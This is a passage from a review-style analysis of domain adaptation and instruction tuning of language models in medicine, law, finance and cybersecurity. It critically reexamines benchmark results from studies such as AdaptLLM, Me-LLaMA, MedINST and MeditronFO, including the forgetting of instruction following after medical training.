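| Text with exercises and general instructions (AdaptLLM) | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

AdaptLLM had the best average in every field, but in finance and law, general instructions alone produced most of the gain. They raised the financial score by 3.6 points, and the complete recipe raised it by 4.8. In law, the gains were 3.6 and 4.3. Biomedicine was the only field that clearly needed both domain text and general instructions.

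Variety among the exercises seems to matter. When Cheng and colleagues kept only one linking phrase for each type of exercise, each document yielded 1.4 exercises instead of 2.1, and the biomedical score dropped from 44.1 to 42.7. Exercises about whether one sentence implies another were a small share, but leaving them out caused a substantial drop. Only these exercises required the model to choose a label, as many of the tests do.

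AdaptLLM did not improve scores on medical licensing questions. LLaMA-7B scored 34.5 before any further training and 33.1 after the full recipe, and the 13-billion-parameter version went from 34.7 to 34.0. The recipe's exercises may teach a model to work with a text it is given, which helps little when a question requires recall.

The method may also depend on the kind of document. *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning* (2025) applied it to full journal articles and textbooks, where it generally did worse than the paper's own method. The paper's explanation is that abstracts are dense with statements that make good questions, while many paragraphs of a long article are not. This comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, so it is not neutral evidence, but the explanation is plausible.

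### Instruction Pre-Training

In a follow-up, *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) replaced the text patterns with a language model that writes the exercises. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to read a passage and produce about five requests with responses. Building the training data in rounds let them put several passages in one sequence, each followed by its own questions and answers. They then trained Llama3-8B on this data and tested it much as in the AdaptLLM study.

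All versions in the table except the first also trained on general instructions.

| Further training of Llama3-8B | Biomedicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 70.1 |
| General instructions only | 58.6 | 73.3 |
| With raw domain text | 58.4 | 72.0 |
| With AdaptLLM's exercises | 58.8 | 73.1 |
| With model-written exercises, one round | 58.5 | 73.1 |
| With model-written exercises, several rounds | 61.3 | 74.7 |

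General instructions alone produced 5.0 of the 7.7 points gained in biomedicine, and adding raw medical text to them brought no further gain. AdaptLLM's exercises raised the score by 0.2 points in biomedicine and lowered it by 0.2 in finance, so this earlier remedy hardly worked on the newer model.

The model-written exercises helped only when the training data came from several rounds. Many of the test prompts contain a series of solved examples, as do the sequences built in several rounds, so the extra gain may come more from practice with that layout than from medical content. On licensing questions, Llama3-8B scored 40.6 before the training, 35.5 after training on raw text, and 38.0 after training with the best recipe.

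The abstract also describes the resulting 8-billion-parameter model as comparable to Llama3-70B or better, but that comparison uses Llama3-70B without any further training. Llama3-70B scored 54.3 on PubMedQA, lower than the 59.8 that the 8-billion-parameter version scored before its further training, so the larger model's scores probably understate its knowledge.

*IKnow* supports the general approach in models that were already instruction-tuned. Training on instruction-style tasks beat plain next-token training on domain text in 19 of 24 comparisons. Across these studies, the requests and responses in the training data raised prompting scores more than the domain text around them did.

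### What tuning changes in the weights

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, tried to isolate the effect of tuning by subtraction. They define a model's tuning vector as the difference between its weights after and before tuning:

$$\mathcal{T} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

They computed this vector for two Aloe medical models, one built on Llama 3 and one on Qwen 2.5, and then subtracted it from the tuned weights. The prompt included a solved example and instructions to reason between two markers, answer in a set format and stop. All figures in the table are percentages.

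| Model | Valid answer format | Stopped after the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 94.7 | 1.0 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3 Aloe | 99.6 | 41.0 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3 Aloe, vector removed | 54.7 | 0.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 99.1 | 10.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Aloe | 100.0 | 97.9 | 80.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Aloe, vector removed | 98.6 | 15.3 | 74.4 |

Tanwar and colleagues take the collapse of the Llama 3 model as evidence that the tuning vector is essential for following instructions. But the definition implies that removing it should give back the base model exactly:

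$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \mathcal{T} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - (\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) = \theta_{\text{base}}$$

The results nearly match the base model's for Qwen 2.5, but for Llama 3 only 54.7% of answers are valid, compared with 94.7% for the base model, and accuracy is about a third as high. Something other than the loss of instruction tuning must have caused most of Llama 3's drop.

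The chat template may have lowered the altered model's scores. Tanwar and colleagues gave the altered model the same prompt as the tuned one, including Llama 3's chat markers. If they tested the original base model with plain text, only the altered model had to handle markers it had never learned. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish in that situation. A mistake in the subtraction could also have lowered the scores, but the altered model still scored 81.2% on BioRed, a test about relations between genes, diseases and chemicals, compared with 80.4% for the base model. Badly damaged weights should have lowered that score as well, unless one label is so common in BioRed that a broken model can do well by repeating it.

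One published response shows another kind of failure. The tuned Llama 3 model answered a question about sickle cell anaemia, but with the vector removed, it copied out the solved example from the prompt, a question about muscle proteins, and answered that instead. This response ends in a correctly formatted "[B]", so it would pass a format check.

The gains from tuning are smaller when measured against the real base models. With an example in the prompt, tuning raised the share of valid answers by 5 points for Llama 3 and by 1 point for Qwen 2.5. Stopping rose much more, from 1% to 41% for Llama 3 and from 10% to 98% for Qwen 2.5. The accuracy gains of 3 and 5 points are less certain because many of the tests are small. Judging by the published percentages, six of the ten have between 11 and 31 questions, yet each counts as much towards the average as a test with 500.

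Tanwar and colleagues also looked at where tuning changes a model. The weights as a whole hardly changed direction, since the cosine similarity between base and tuned weights, which is 1 when they point the same way, was above 0.997 for every pair. They also measured how much of each change lies along directions the base model's matrix already uses. For Llama 3 Aloe, the share was at least 75% in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, but only 28% in two matrices of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They conclude that tuning mainly adds new directions to those two matrices.

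That contrast may come from the shape of the matrices. In Llama 3 8B, each of the two turns 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so the directions it uses can fill at most 29% of the output space. A random change would score about 29%, and medical tuning scored 28%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a random change would score about 19%, and tuning scored 20% and 21%. So the measurement gives little reason to think medical tuning affects these matrices in any special way.

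According to the review in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), tuning makes a model attend more to the words of the instruction, and the final layers matter most for following it. Consistent with this, Tanwar and colleagues found that neuron activity in the base and tuned Llama 3 models differs most in the last layers, but they found no such trend for Qwen 2.5.

### Questions and answers in recent pretraining data

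Qwen 2.5 might have survived the subtraction because its pretraining data already contained requests and responses. Liu and colleagues suspected this and offer the clearest support for it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% when given only the question and 23.8% when the prompt also included four solved examples, and its pretraining data included question-answer pairs of the kind used for chat models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise describes Qwen2.5 base models as strong at following instructions.

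This could explain the contrast between 98.6% and 54.7% if the altered models' prompts contained chat markers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still averaged 26.5% in Liu and colleagues' tests with such markers, so it could evidently process them to some extent. But Tanwar and colleagues didn't examine pretraining data, and the unaltered base models differ by only 4.4 points in valid answers. Given Qwen3-1.7B-Base's gibberish, we also can't assume that every Qwen base model can handle a chat template.

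*Instruction Pre-Training* comes close to a controlled test, because it compares models that differ in nearly nothing but their pretraining data. Cheng and colleagues trained 500-million-parameter models from scratch on the same number of tokens, with and without model-written exercises in a fifth of the web texts. The model trained with exercises scored 62.0% on a yes-or-no reading test, compared with 57.5% for the other model, and 54.8% compared with 50.3% on easy science questions. It also quickly overtook the other model on MMLU during later instruction tuning. This shows that such data can make a base model easier to tune, though the researchers measured only accuracy, not how often each model answered at all.

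The choice of base model may therefore matter as much as the domain corpus. A developer who repeats Meditron's recipe with a recent base model may start with one that already answers many questions, an ability Llama 2 had much less of. The developer could then mistakenly credit continued pretraining for answers that came from the base model's existing ability.

### Does tuning teach tasks or the form of answers?

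If recent base models can already answer, instruction tuning may teach them little except form. *LIMA* (2023) made the best-known case for this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. The LIMA model was tuned on only 1,000 examples, yet raters tended to prefer its responses to those of Alpaca 65B, which was tuned on 52 times as much data.

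Preferences between answers to everyday requests can't show what a model learned, because a fluent answer in the right style may be preferred whether or not tuning added any ability. Kung and Peng (2023) used tasks with correct answers in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* They tuned T5, a 770-million-parameter model from Google, on hundreds of tasks and tested it on 119 others. With one training example per task, the share of classification answers that used a permitted label rose from 27% to 97%, and accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random scored 42.6%, so the model had learned the form of the answers, but its score showed almost no other learning.

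They also cut the descriptions of classification tasks to lists of labels and removed the descriptions of other tasks entirely. Models trained and tested this way did nearly as well as those with full descriptions. In a separate test, they put wrong answers in the solved examples in the training prompts. This made little difference with up to 50 training examples per task, but with 200, models whose prompts had correct answers did slightly better.

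The results seem to conflict with those for FLAN, which did much worse when Wei and colleagues trained it without instructions. The prompts may explain the difference. In the experiments with shortened descriptions, Kung and Peng left two solved examples in each prompt, and a model can often infer the task from those. FLAN's zero-shot prompts had no solved examples.

Results from larger models weaken the case that tuning teaches only form. Kung and Peng also tuned LLaMA-7B, and its accuracy on classification tasks rose from 4.4% to 59.2%, compared with the 42.6% expected from guessing. Learning the right format can explain much of that rise, but not the roughly 17 points above chance. Those points could reflect knowledge from pretraining that the model had been unable to express, or skill it gained from the training tasks. Alpaca-7B, which was tuned on varied requests, used the content of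 its instructions. Its score on tasks that required it to write text fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when the task descriptions were removed.

Kung and Peng's comparison with T0, another instruction-tuned model, shows how answer format can distort a ranking. T0 scored 34.0%, below random guessing, because only 65% of its answers used a permitted label. With constrained decoding, T0 scored 51.3% and overtook the T5 model, which rose from 44.3% to 47.1%.

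Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute has lasted partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely. They propose to measure how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

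$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program includes everything added to the model, such as a prompt, training examples or changed weights. URIAL's prompt of about a thousand tokens would be a program of a few kilobytes. By this definition, the hypothesis holds for a task if the shortest program is very long without the pretrained model but short with it.

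Nobody can compute the true minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that work. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Some programs of only 151 kilobytes produced strong results, but getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes or even gigabytes. After the developers had tuned the model, far shorter programs reached the same level.

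This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. A small amount of information can make a pretrained model useful, as LIMA suggested. The long programs fit the observation by critics such as Lambert that scores on many tasks keep rising with much more tuning. The evidence is stronger for tasks where the search found a short program than for tasks where it found only a long one, because the search may have missed a shorter program.

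None of the three tasks was medical, so they don't show how much data it takes to adapt a medical base model. If the model already holds the relevant facts, a small set of example requests and responses may be enough to teach it to use them in answers. If it doesn't, tuning is a poor way to supply them, because *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites evidence that forcing new knowledge into a model during tuning makes it invent more false statements.

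## What changes when instruction tuning is added to a domain model?

Instruction tuning can turn a domain model that gives almost no readable answers into one that gives many correct ones. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Me-LLaMA*, tested a 13-billion-parameter medical model on MedQA with the same prompts before and after instruction tuning, and its accuracy rose from 0.0% to 42.7%. Gains tend to be largest on the kinds of task in the tuning data. On other tasks, a tuned model may answer in the right form but still miss most of the content.

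### The same model before and after

Xie and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 on 129 billion tokens, four fifths from biomedical papers and clinical notes and the rest from general text. They then instruction-tuned the model on 214,595 requests and responses. They used the same zero-shot prompts to test the model at every stage, so the comparison is close to a controlled test.

The table gives accuracy in percent. For the last column, the researchers skipped instruction tuning and fine-tuned the domain model on each test's own training questions.

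| Test and model size | Llama 2 | After continued pretraining | After instruction tuning | Fine-tuned on the test's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 49.3 |
| MedMCQA, 13B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 44.9 | 55.7 |
| PubMedQA, 13B | 21.6 | 26.6 | 70.0 | 80.2 |
| MedQA, 70B | 0.5 | 28.1 | 52.3 | 62.3 |
| MedMCQA, 70B | 1.2 | 44.7 | 53.9 | 64.3 |
| PubMedQA, 70B | 13.2 | 68.2 | 76.8 | 81.4 |

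Guessing would score at least 20% on MedQA, so wrong answers alone can't explain a score of zero. When Xie and colleagues checked the 13B models' responses by hand, they found that the models hadn't followed the instructions and that the automatic score didn't reflect their true performance.

The fine-tuned scores help separate medical knowledge from the ability to follow the task format. After fine-tuning, the original Llama 2 13B scored 46.7% on MedQA, only 2.6 points below the domain model, so continued pretraining had added little, and none of that gain showed in the zero-shot score. Instruction tuning brought the domain model most of the way to its fine-tuned score, although the listed sources of the tuning data don't include MedQA. They do include 34,000 medical flash cards, so tuning may also have added some facts. Comparing the probabilities the untuned model gave to each answer option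 would have shown how much it already knew.

The 70B results don't fit this account as neatly. Continued pretraining raised MedQA accuracy by 28 points without fine-tuning, but by only 2.5 points when the models with and without it were both fine-tuned. Most of the 28-point gain must therefore be in form, even though the training text wasn't instruction data. The general text in the corpus probably contained some questions with answers, but the 13B model hardly improved after the same kind of training. A large base model may be so close to answering that a small shift in its predictions is enough.

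General instruction tuning doesn't guarantee readable answers to medical questions. Llama-2-13B-chat, which Meta tuned for conversation, scored 9.7% on MedQA with these prompts, well below chance. Even after medical tuning, the 13B model sometimes wrote "Avoid immune destruction" where the label was "avoiding immune destruction", and added invisible characters to other answers. Its summaries of PubMed papers also got worse, with the word-overlap score ROUGE-L falling from 16.8 to 11.6.

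Instruction tuning takes far less processor time than continued pretraining. For one pass through the data, Xie and colleagues report about 70 hours on 8 processors for instruction tuning and 700 hours on 160 processors for continued pretraining, a ratio of 1 to 200 in processor time. They limited the compute needed by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

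### Building a training example from a labelled record

Much medical instruction data comes from datasets that experts labelled for other purposes. Han, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *MedINST*, converted 98 of them, writing instructions that explain the input, define the task and specify the output format. Suppose a record contains the sentence "He has type 2 diabetes and takes metformin", and an annotator has marked "type 2 diabetes" as a disease. A developer could turn this invented record into a training example as follows:

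1. Copy the sentence without its labels. This is the input.
2. Explain the input: "You will see a sentence from a clinical note."
3. Define the task: "Find every disease that the sentence mentions." Any special rules the annotators followed, such as ignoring general words like "illness", belong here too.
4. Specify the output form: "Write B after the first word of a disease name, I after each further word of the name and O after every other word."
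5. Rewrite the annotator's labels in this form to make the response: "He O, has O, type B, 2 I, diabetes I, and O, takes O, metformin O".
6. Put the instruction, input and response into a fixed template and train the model to predict the response.

The same record can yield a second example that asks for a plain list, with the response "type 2 diabetes". Han and colleagues used both forms, with word-by-word labels for single sentences and lists for longer passages. For multiple-choice questions, they used the full text of the correct option as the response instead of its letter. This also prevents an answer parser from mistaking the article "A" for an answer.

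Training examples with no name to mark are also useful, because without them a model could learn that every sentence contains a disease name. In the data that Keloth and colleagues built, 46% of the 22,484 examples were of this kind.

Developers also vary the wording of the instructions so the model learns to respond to a request's meaning rather than to one fixed phrase. Rohanian, Nouriborji and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the effectiveness of instruction tuning in biomedical language processing*, wrote 5 to 10 instructions for each dataset and chose one at random for each example. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating and Building Versatile Large Language Models for Medicine*, had five people describe each newly converted task in three ways, then used GPT-4 to write more versions. Their collection has about 19,000 instructions for 122 tasks.

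Varying the wording is a sensible precaution because Hariprasad's scores changed so much between prompts, but neither team reports a version trained with a single wording, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The evidence for varying the data is better. Keloth and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of reported names that are correct with the share of true names that the model finds. For diseases, F1 was 0.762 when they tuned a model only on disease examples and 0.876 when they added examples about chemicals and genes.

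A more detailed task definition made no noticeable difference, probably because the model can infer the annotators' rules from thousands of labelled examples. The number of examples mattered more. Halving it lowered the scores by 1 to 3 points, and keeping only a tenth lowered them by 11 to 14.

### What tuning did for Llama 2

Rohanian and colleagues made Llama2-MedTuned by tuning the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on about 200,000 examples. Slightly more than half were medical conversations and questions. The rest covered finding names, identifying relations, classifying documents and drawing inferences. The experiment shows what medical instruction tuning can do without continued pretraining on medical text.

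When asked to label names, the untuned Llama 2 didn't keep to the required format, so the researchers couldn't score its output reliably. The usual F1 calculation needs a label for every word of the original sentence. If a response drops words, adds some or turns into an explanation, a program can't match labels to words. The table's Llama 2 scores for the five tests on scientific papers come from another study, cited by Rohanian and colleagues. The MedNLI score is their own. The specialised models are BioBERT for the papers and BioClinicalBERT for the clinical tests. All scores are F1 except those for MedNLI, which are accuracy in percent.

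| Test | What the model must find | Llama 2, untuned | MedTuned-7B | MedTuned-13B | Specialised BERT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | Diseases | 4.58 | 87.18 | 85.69 | 88.62 |
| BC5CDR-disease | Diseases | 5.68 | 83.92 | 85.46 | 86.67 |
| BC5CDR-chem | Chemicals | 12.21 | 93.88 | 94.51 | 94.73 |
| BC2GM | Genes | 5.95 | 76.46 | 79.12 | 87.62 |
| JNLPBA | Terms from molecular biology | 4.30 | 82.30 | 81.31 | 80.33 |
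| i2b2-2012 | Six kinds of clinical term | Not given | 80.67 | 80.64 | 82.98 |
| i2b2-2010 | Relations between clinical terms | Not given | 89.35 | 93.14 | 93.58 |
| MedNLI | Whether one statement follows from another | 37.20 | 79.21 | 89.46 | 82.41 |

MedNLI is the most informative result because the untuned Llama 2 already gave consistent output that the researchers could score. The test permits three answers (entailment, contradiction and neutral), so guessing would be right about 33% of the time, and the untuned model was right 37.20% of the time. Tuning raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, and little of that gain can come from better-formatted answers. The model learned the task from a tuning set that included MedNLI's own training pairs.

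Xie and colleagues' results support this reading. They list no inference task among the sources of their instruction data, and their instruction-tuned 13B model had a macro F1 of only 47.2 on MedNLI. The version without instruction tuning reached 90.3 after fine-tuning on MedNLI's training data.

The 13B model beat the specialised BERT model on only two of the eight tests, although it is far larger. Its advantage is that one model handles all eight tasks and ordinary medical questions too. Adding data didn't always help. When Rohanian and colleagues used 200,000 question-answering examples from PMC-LLaMA's collection instead of 50,000, scores fell by 0.6 to 2.4 points on all five tests of scientific papers. The extra questions reduced the share of labelling examples in the mix.

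### Valid output that misses most of the content

A correctly formatted response can still leave out most of what the user asked for. In *Comparative analysis of generative LLMs for labeling entities in clinical notes*, del Moral-González, Gómez-Adorno and Ramos-Flores (2025) asked six general-purpose models to find diseases, symptoms and procedures in 90 clinical cases, without giving them any solved examples. In one prompt they asked for a simple structure with three lists, and in another they asked for JSON in which every term had its own entry with a category.

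The researchers counted a response as valid if a program could read at least one term from it in the requested format. The table gives validity as a percentage and F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Tuned to follow instructions or chat? | Valid, simple lists | Valid, JSON | F1, simple lists | F1, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No | 16 | 16 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Yes | 59 | 34 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
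| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | Yes | 99 | 16 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 13 | 11 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Yes | 98 | 99 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Yes | 86 | 98 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The two Mistral-7B models allow a close comparison of a model with and without instruction tuning, although the tuned one is a later release. Tuning raised the share of valid responses from 13% to 98% for lists and from 11% to 99% for JSON. Yet the tuned model recovered only 10.2% of the labelled terms with lists and 5.6% with JSON, the more complex format.

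The same loss appeared when the researchers counted more leniently, searching each response for the known terms and ignoring format and category. Mixtral mentioned 42.8% of the terms when the prompt asked for no particular format, 36.5% when it asked for lists and 19.3% when it asked for JSON. The prompts also differed in wording, so format may not account for the whole drop. For clinical work, the result supports asking for a simple structure and converting it into JSON with ordinary software.

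CodeLlama shows that compliance with one format does not reliably predict compliance with another. Its share of valid responses fell from 99% with lists to 16% with JSON, because it often began to explain or diagnose the case. Even the valid JSON responses contained no correct terms. The model may have copied placeholders such as "entity1" from the sample in the prompt. A program can read these placeholders, but they match nothing in the record.

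The scores probably understate the models' ability somewhat, because the cases and their labels are machine translations from Spanish and some labels are awkward. But even BERT models that del Moral-González and colleagues fine-tuned on 910 similar cases reached an F1 of 54.5 to 57.9, far above any generative model's score for formatted output.

### Familiar tasks and new ones

Wu and colleagues built a collection of 5 million medical instruction examples from 58 datasets, the largest discussed so far except for that of Han and colleagues. They used it to tune MMed-Llama 3, a multilingual medical model with 8 billion parameters, and called the result MMedIns-Llama 3. They gave every model in their comparison three solved examples, except on multiple-choice questions.

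The comparison doesn't include MMed-Llama 3 before instruction tuning. *Towards building multilingual language model for medicine*, the paper on that model, reports fine-tuning open models before comparing them because their zero-shot answers were so poor. The closest baseline is Llama 3 8B, so the differences below combine the effects of medical pretraining and instruction tuning.

| Task and measure | Llama 3 8B | MMedIns-Llama 3 | GPT-4 |
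|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exams, average accuracy | 62.2 | 63.9 | 75.3 |
| Finding names, average F1 | 23.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Diagnosis from a fixed list, accuracy | 33.7 | 97.5 | 58.1 |
| Critical triage, yes or no, accuracy | 8.8 | 63.1 | 60.1 |
| Return to emergency care within 72 hours, yes or no, accuracy | 9.3 | 52.7 | 58.1 |

The two yes-or-no tasks help to distinguish format failures from gaps in knowledge. A model that gave readable answers would be unlikely to get nine in ten wrong, and Wu and colleagues report that Llama 3 often failed to follow the format of the examples. Two other models in the comparison, Mistral and Meditron, both scored 45.7% on triage and 48.5% on returns, probably because each gave the same answer for every patient. If so, always giving the opposite answer would score 54.3% and 51.5%.

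Instruction tuning raises the model's score on predicting returns by 43 points, but the tuned model does only about one point better than a constant answer, so almost all of the gain comes from answering in the right form. On triage, it does about nine points better than a constant answer, which suggests that it learned something about the patients.

The largest gains came on tasks where the tuning data included training examples from the same datasets. On multiple-choice exams, where Llama 3 already gave usable answers, the average rose by less than two points. Wu and colleagues say they haven't yet seen their models generalise to unseen clinical tasks, and suggest that 122 tasks may be too few.

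Other studies also find that models do worse outside their tuning data, even on familiar tasks. The second version of Keloth and colleagues' model had an F1 of 0.880 on the disease dataset it trained on and 0.669 on another. One reason is that the model had learned one team's labelling habits along with the general task. It tended to mark longer phrases, such as "sustained hypertension", where the second dataset's annotators marked the shortest sufficient phrase, such as "hypertension". Counting partial matches raised the second score to 0.811.

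Xie and colleagues tested their 13B model on a kind of task that their instruction data don't list, finding names in clinical notes. Instruction tuning raised the model's score from 3.0 to 26.3, while fine-tuning on about 61,000 examples of the task gave 90.6. Another of their tables gives 16.6 for the instruction-tuned model, so the size of the gain from instruction tuning is uncertain. The model often listed terms that weren't in the sentence.

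Some tests of "unseen tasks" use new datasets but types of task the model was trained on. Han and colleagues set aside 32 datasets to test generalisation and report that tuning on the others improved it. But all 32 belong to categories, such as translation or relation extraction, that also appear in the training data. Thirteen of them involve finding names, a task that 43 training datasets cover. This tests whether a model can handle a new dataset, which is what many hospitals need, but it is a weaker test than FLAN's, which left out whole types of task.

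A model tuned on a narrow set of tasks can do badly on others. Wu and colleagues tested a version of Meditron-7B that they describe as fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. Its average F1 for finding names was 2.0, even with three examples in the prompt. Its older base model may also have contributed to the low score.

### Tuning models that can already answer

In *DocTalk*, Gohar, Mozumder and colleagues (2026) tuned six models on questions about hospital discharge summaries. Most of the models had already received instruction tuning, including three with "Instruct" in their names, so the experiment mainly shows what a second, specialised round adds. A language model wrote the 500 questions and answers from real summaries, and a licensed medical expert reviewed each pair. The researchers used LoRA, training a number of parameters equal to about 0.36% of each model's total.

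Average scores rose by 0.18 for ROUGE-L and by 0.26 for UMLS-F1, which compares the medical concepts in an answer with those in a reference answer. Llama-3-Med42-8B, the best model after tuning, went from 0.21 to 0.49 on UMLS-F1. Gohar and colleagues interpret this as greater clinical correctness, but brevity alone can raise the score. Suppose the reference contains one concept and a model names it along with three others from the record. Its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1, so

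$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.4.$$

The reference answers were short, and tuning taught the models to write similar ones. If the model learns to stop after the first concept, its score rises to 1 without any new knowledge. A doctor may well prefer shorter answers, but a higher score could reflect either better style or better understanding of the record.

To see whether the gains carried over to new tasks, the researchers also tested two of the models on questions from PubMedQA, which they had left out of the tuning data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 93.1% to 97.7% and Llama-3-Med42-8B from 93.5% to 94.3%. However, the correct answer was "yes" for 92.8% of the questions, so always answering "yes" would have scored nearly as well as either model did before tuning.

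The published precision and recall show that most of the larger gain came from a greater tendency to say "yes". After tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right on 98.3% of the questions whose answer was "yes", up from 93.0%, but its accuracy on those whose answer was "no" fell from about 94% to about 90%. The average of the two rates barely changed. Gohar and colleagues also list the 97.7% beside scores such as 78.0% for a human expert, but their analysis leaves out "maybe", which the standard test includes.

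### Law and cybersecurity

*SaulLM-7B* (2024) describes a version of Mistral-7B that was given continued pretraining on legal text and tested on LegalBench-Instruct, a collection of legal tasks. Before instruction tuning, the model scored 0.38, about the same as Llama 2's 7B chat model, which had no special legal training. After tuning on general instructions, without any legal ones, it scored 0.59.

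Mistral-7B-Instruct, the best open instruction-tuned model in the comparison, scored 0.55. Legal pretraining may therefore add about 4 points when both models are instruction-tuned, although their tuning data differed. General instructions added much more, 21 points, probably mostly by improving the use of knowledge from pretraining. Adding legal instructions raised the score again, which could be due to practice with legal tasks as well as new knowledge.

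In cybersecurity, Foundation-Sec-8B followed the same path from base model to domain model to instruction-tuned model. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) reports that continued pretraining raised scores by just over 3 points on security tests whose prompts included solved examples. The developers measured the tuned version's instruction following directly, using IFEval and AlpacaEval 2. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses obey requirements such as a length limit, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare responses with those of a reference model.

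According to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), the security model scored 81.1% on IFEval, against 79.1% for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's tuned version of the same base model. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 35.5 against 24.5. These results show that a domain model can follow general instructions about as well as its general-purpose counterpart, though they don't show how much tuning improved the security model. The security model was weaker in general knowledge, scoring 60.2% on MMLU against 67.9%.

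## Can later medical training undo instruction following?

Later medical training can undo much of a model's instruction following, even while making its exam answers easier to read. *MeditronFO* (first published in May 2026, since revised) describes how a team at EPFL further trained six instruction-tuned models on about 534,000 medical examples. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, four of the models lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points, one lost 5.5 and one gained 2.6. Unreadable answers to medical exam questions became rarer in four of the six.

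### How new training overwrites old behaviour

Later medical training can weaken instruction following because it can change the weights that instruction tuning adjusted. The weights that make a model keep to a word limit also help it choose the next word of a discharge letter. The loss covers only the new training text, so an update that makes that text more probable lowers the loss even if it weakens the model's response to word limits, and nothing in the training corrects this.

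Continued pretraining can do this because domain documents contain so few requests, which may be why Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score collapsed in *IKnow*.

Training on requests and responses can also undo instruction following if the responses all look alike. Suppose a tuned model answers "Name the first-line drug for type 2 diabetes in one word" with "Metformin". A developer then trains it on thousands of exam questions, each followed by a paragraph of reasoning and a line such as "Answer: (B)". Because the form never changes, the model can predict it without using the format instructions in the request. The easiest way to lower the loss is to make a paragraph and a letter more probable after any medical request, including requests for a one-word answer.

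*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies that support this account. One found that when fine-tuned models got worse at other tasks, it was mainly because they followed instructions less well. The other found that fine-tuning distorts how a model infers which task a prompt sets, but doesn't erase its ability to do the task. If so, much of the lost behaviour should be recoverable.

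### Six models before and after

IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one or more requirements that a program can verify. An invented example is "Explain what a stent does in exactly three bullet points, without using a comma." The program counts the bullet points and the commas. It doesn't check whether the explanation is true, and it can't check a requirement such as "explain this gently to a frightened patient". The EPFL team used the strictest scoring, under which a response passes only if it meets every requirement in its prompt.

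The table gives IFEval scores and the average share of unreadable answers on four medical exams, both in percent. The last column gives the average length, in characters, of the models' answers on HealthBench, a test of open-ended health conversations.

| Model | IFEval | Change | Unreadable exam answers | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 70.1 → 38.6 | −31.4 | 1.0 → 0.1 | 1,644 → 5,023 |
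| Apertus-70B | 63.4 → 42.9 | −20.5 | 2.7 → 0.1 | 3,250 → 5,061 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74.7 → 54.7 | −20.0 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 4,749 → 5,509 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 59.2 → 41.6 | −17.6 | 2.3 → 4.2 | 1,142 → 3,651 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 71.2 → 65.6 | −5.5 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 2,233 → 4,534 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 69.3 → 71.9 | +2.6 | 6.4 → 0.6 | 1,410 → 3,440 |

Apertus-8B met every requirement in 379 of the 541 prompts before the medical training and in 209 afterwards. That training took 51 minutes on eight processors. Each IFEval score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so OLMo's gain could be due to chance and EuroLLM-22B's loss is borderline. The other four losses are far too large to be due to chance.

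The team had tried to protect the earlier tuning by keeping each model's own chat template. This meant the model didn't have to learn new markers, but the medical training still changed the text it writes right after the marker that opens its reply. That is where a user would notice whether it follows instructions.

### Why exam answers improved while the general skill declined

The training data explain much of the contrast. By the team's count, about 475,000 of the 534,000 examples (89%) are multiple-choice questions. A larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, wrote the responses. It had eight attempts at each multiple-choice question, and the team dropped the question if none reached the listed answer. The models were therefore trained on hundreds of thousands of responses in which gpt-oss-120b works through a medical question and chooses an option. Medical exams require the same kind of response,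 while IFEval requires many other kinds.

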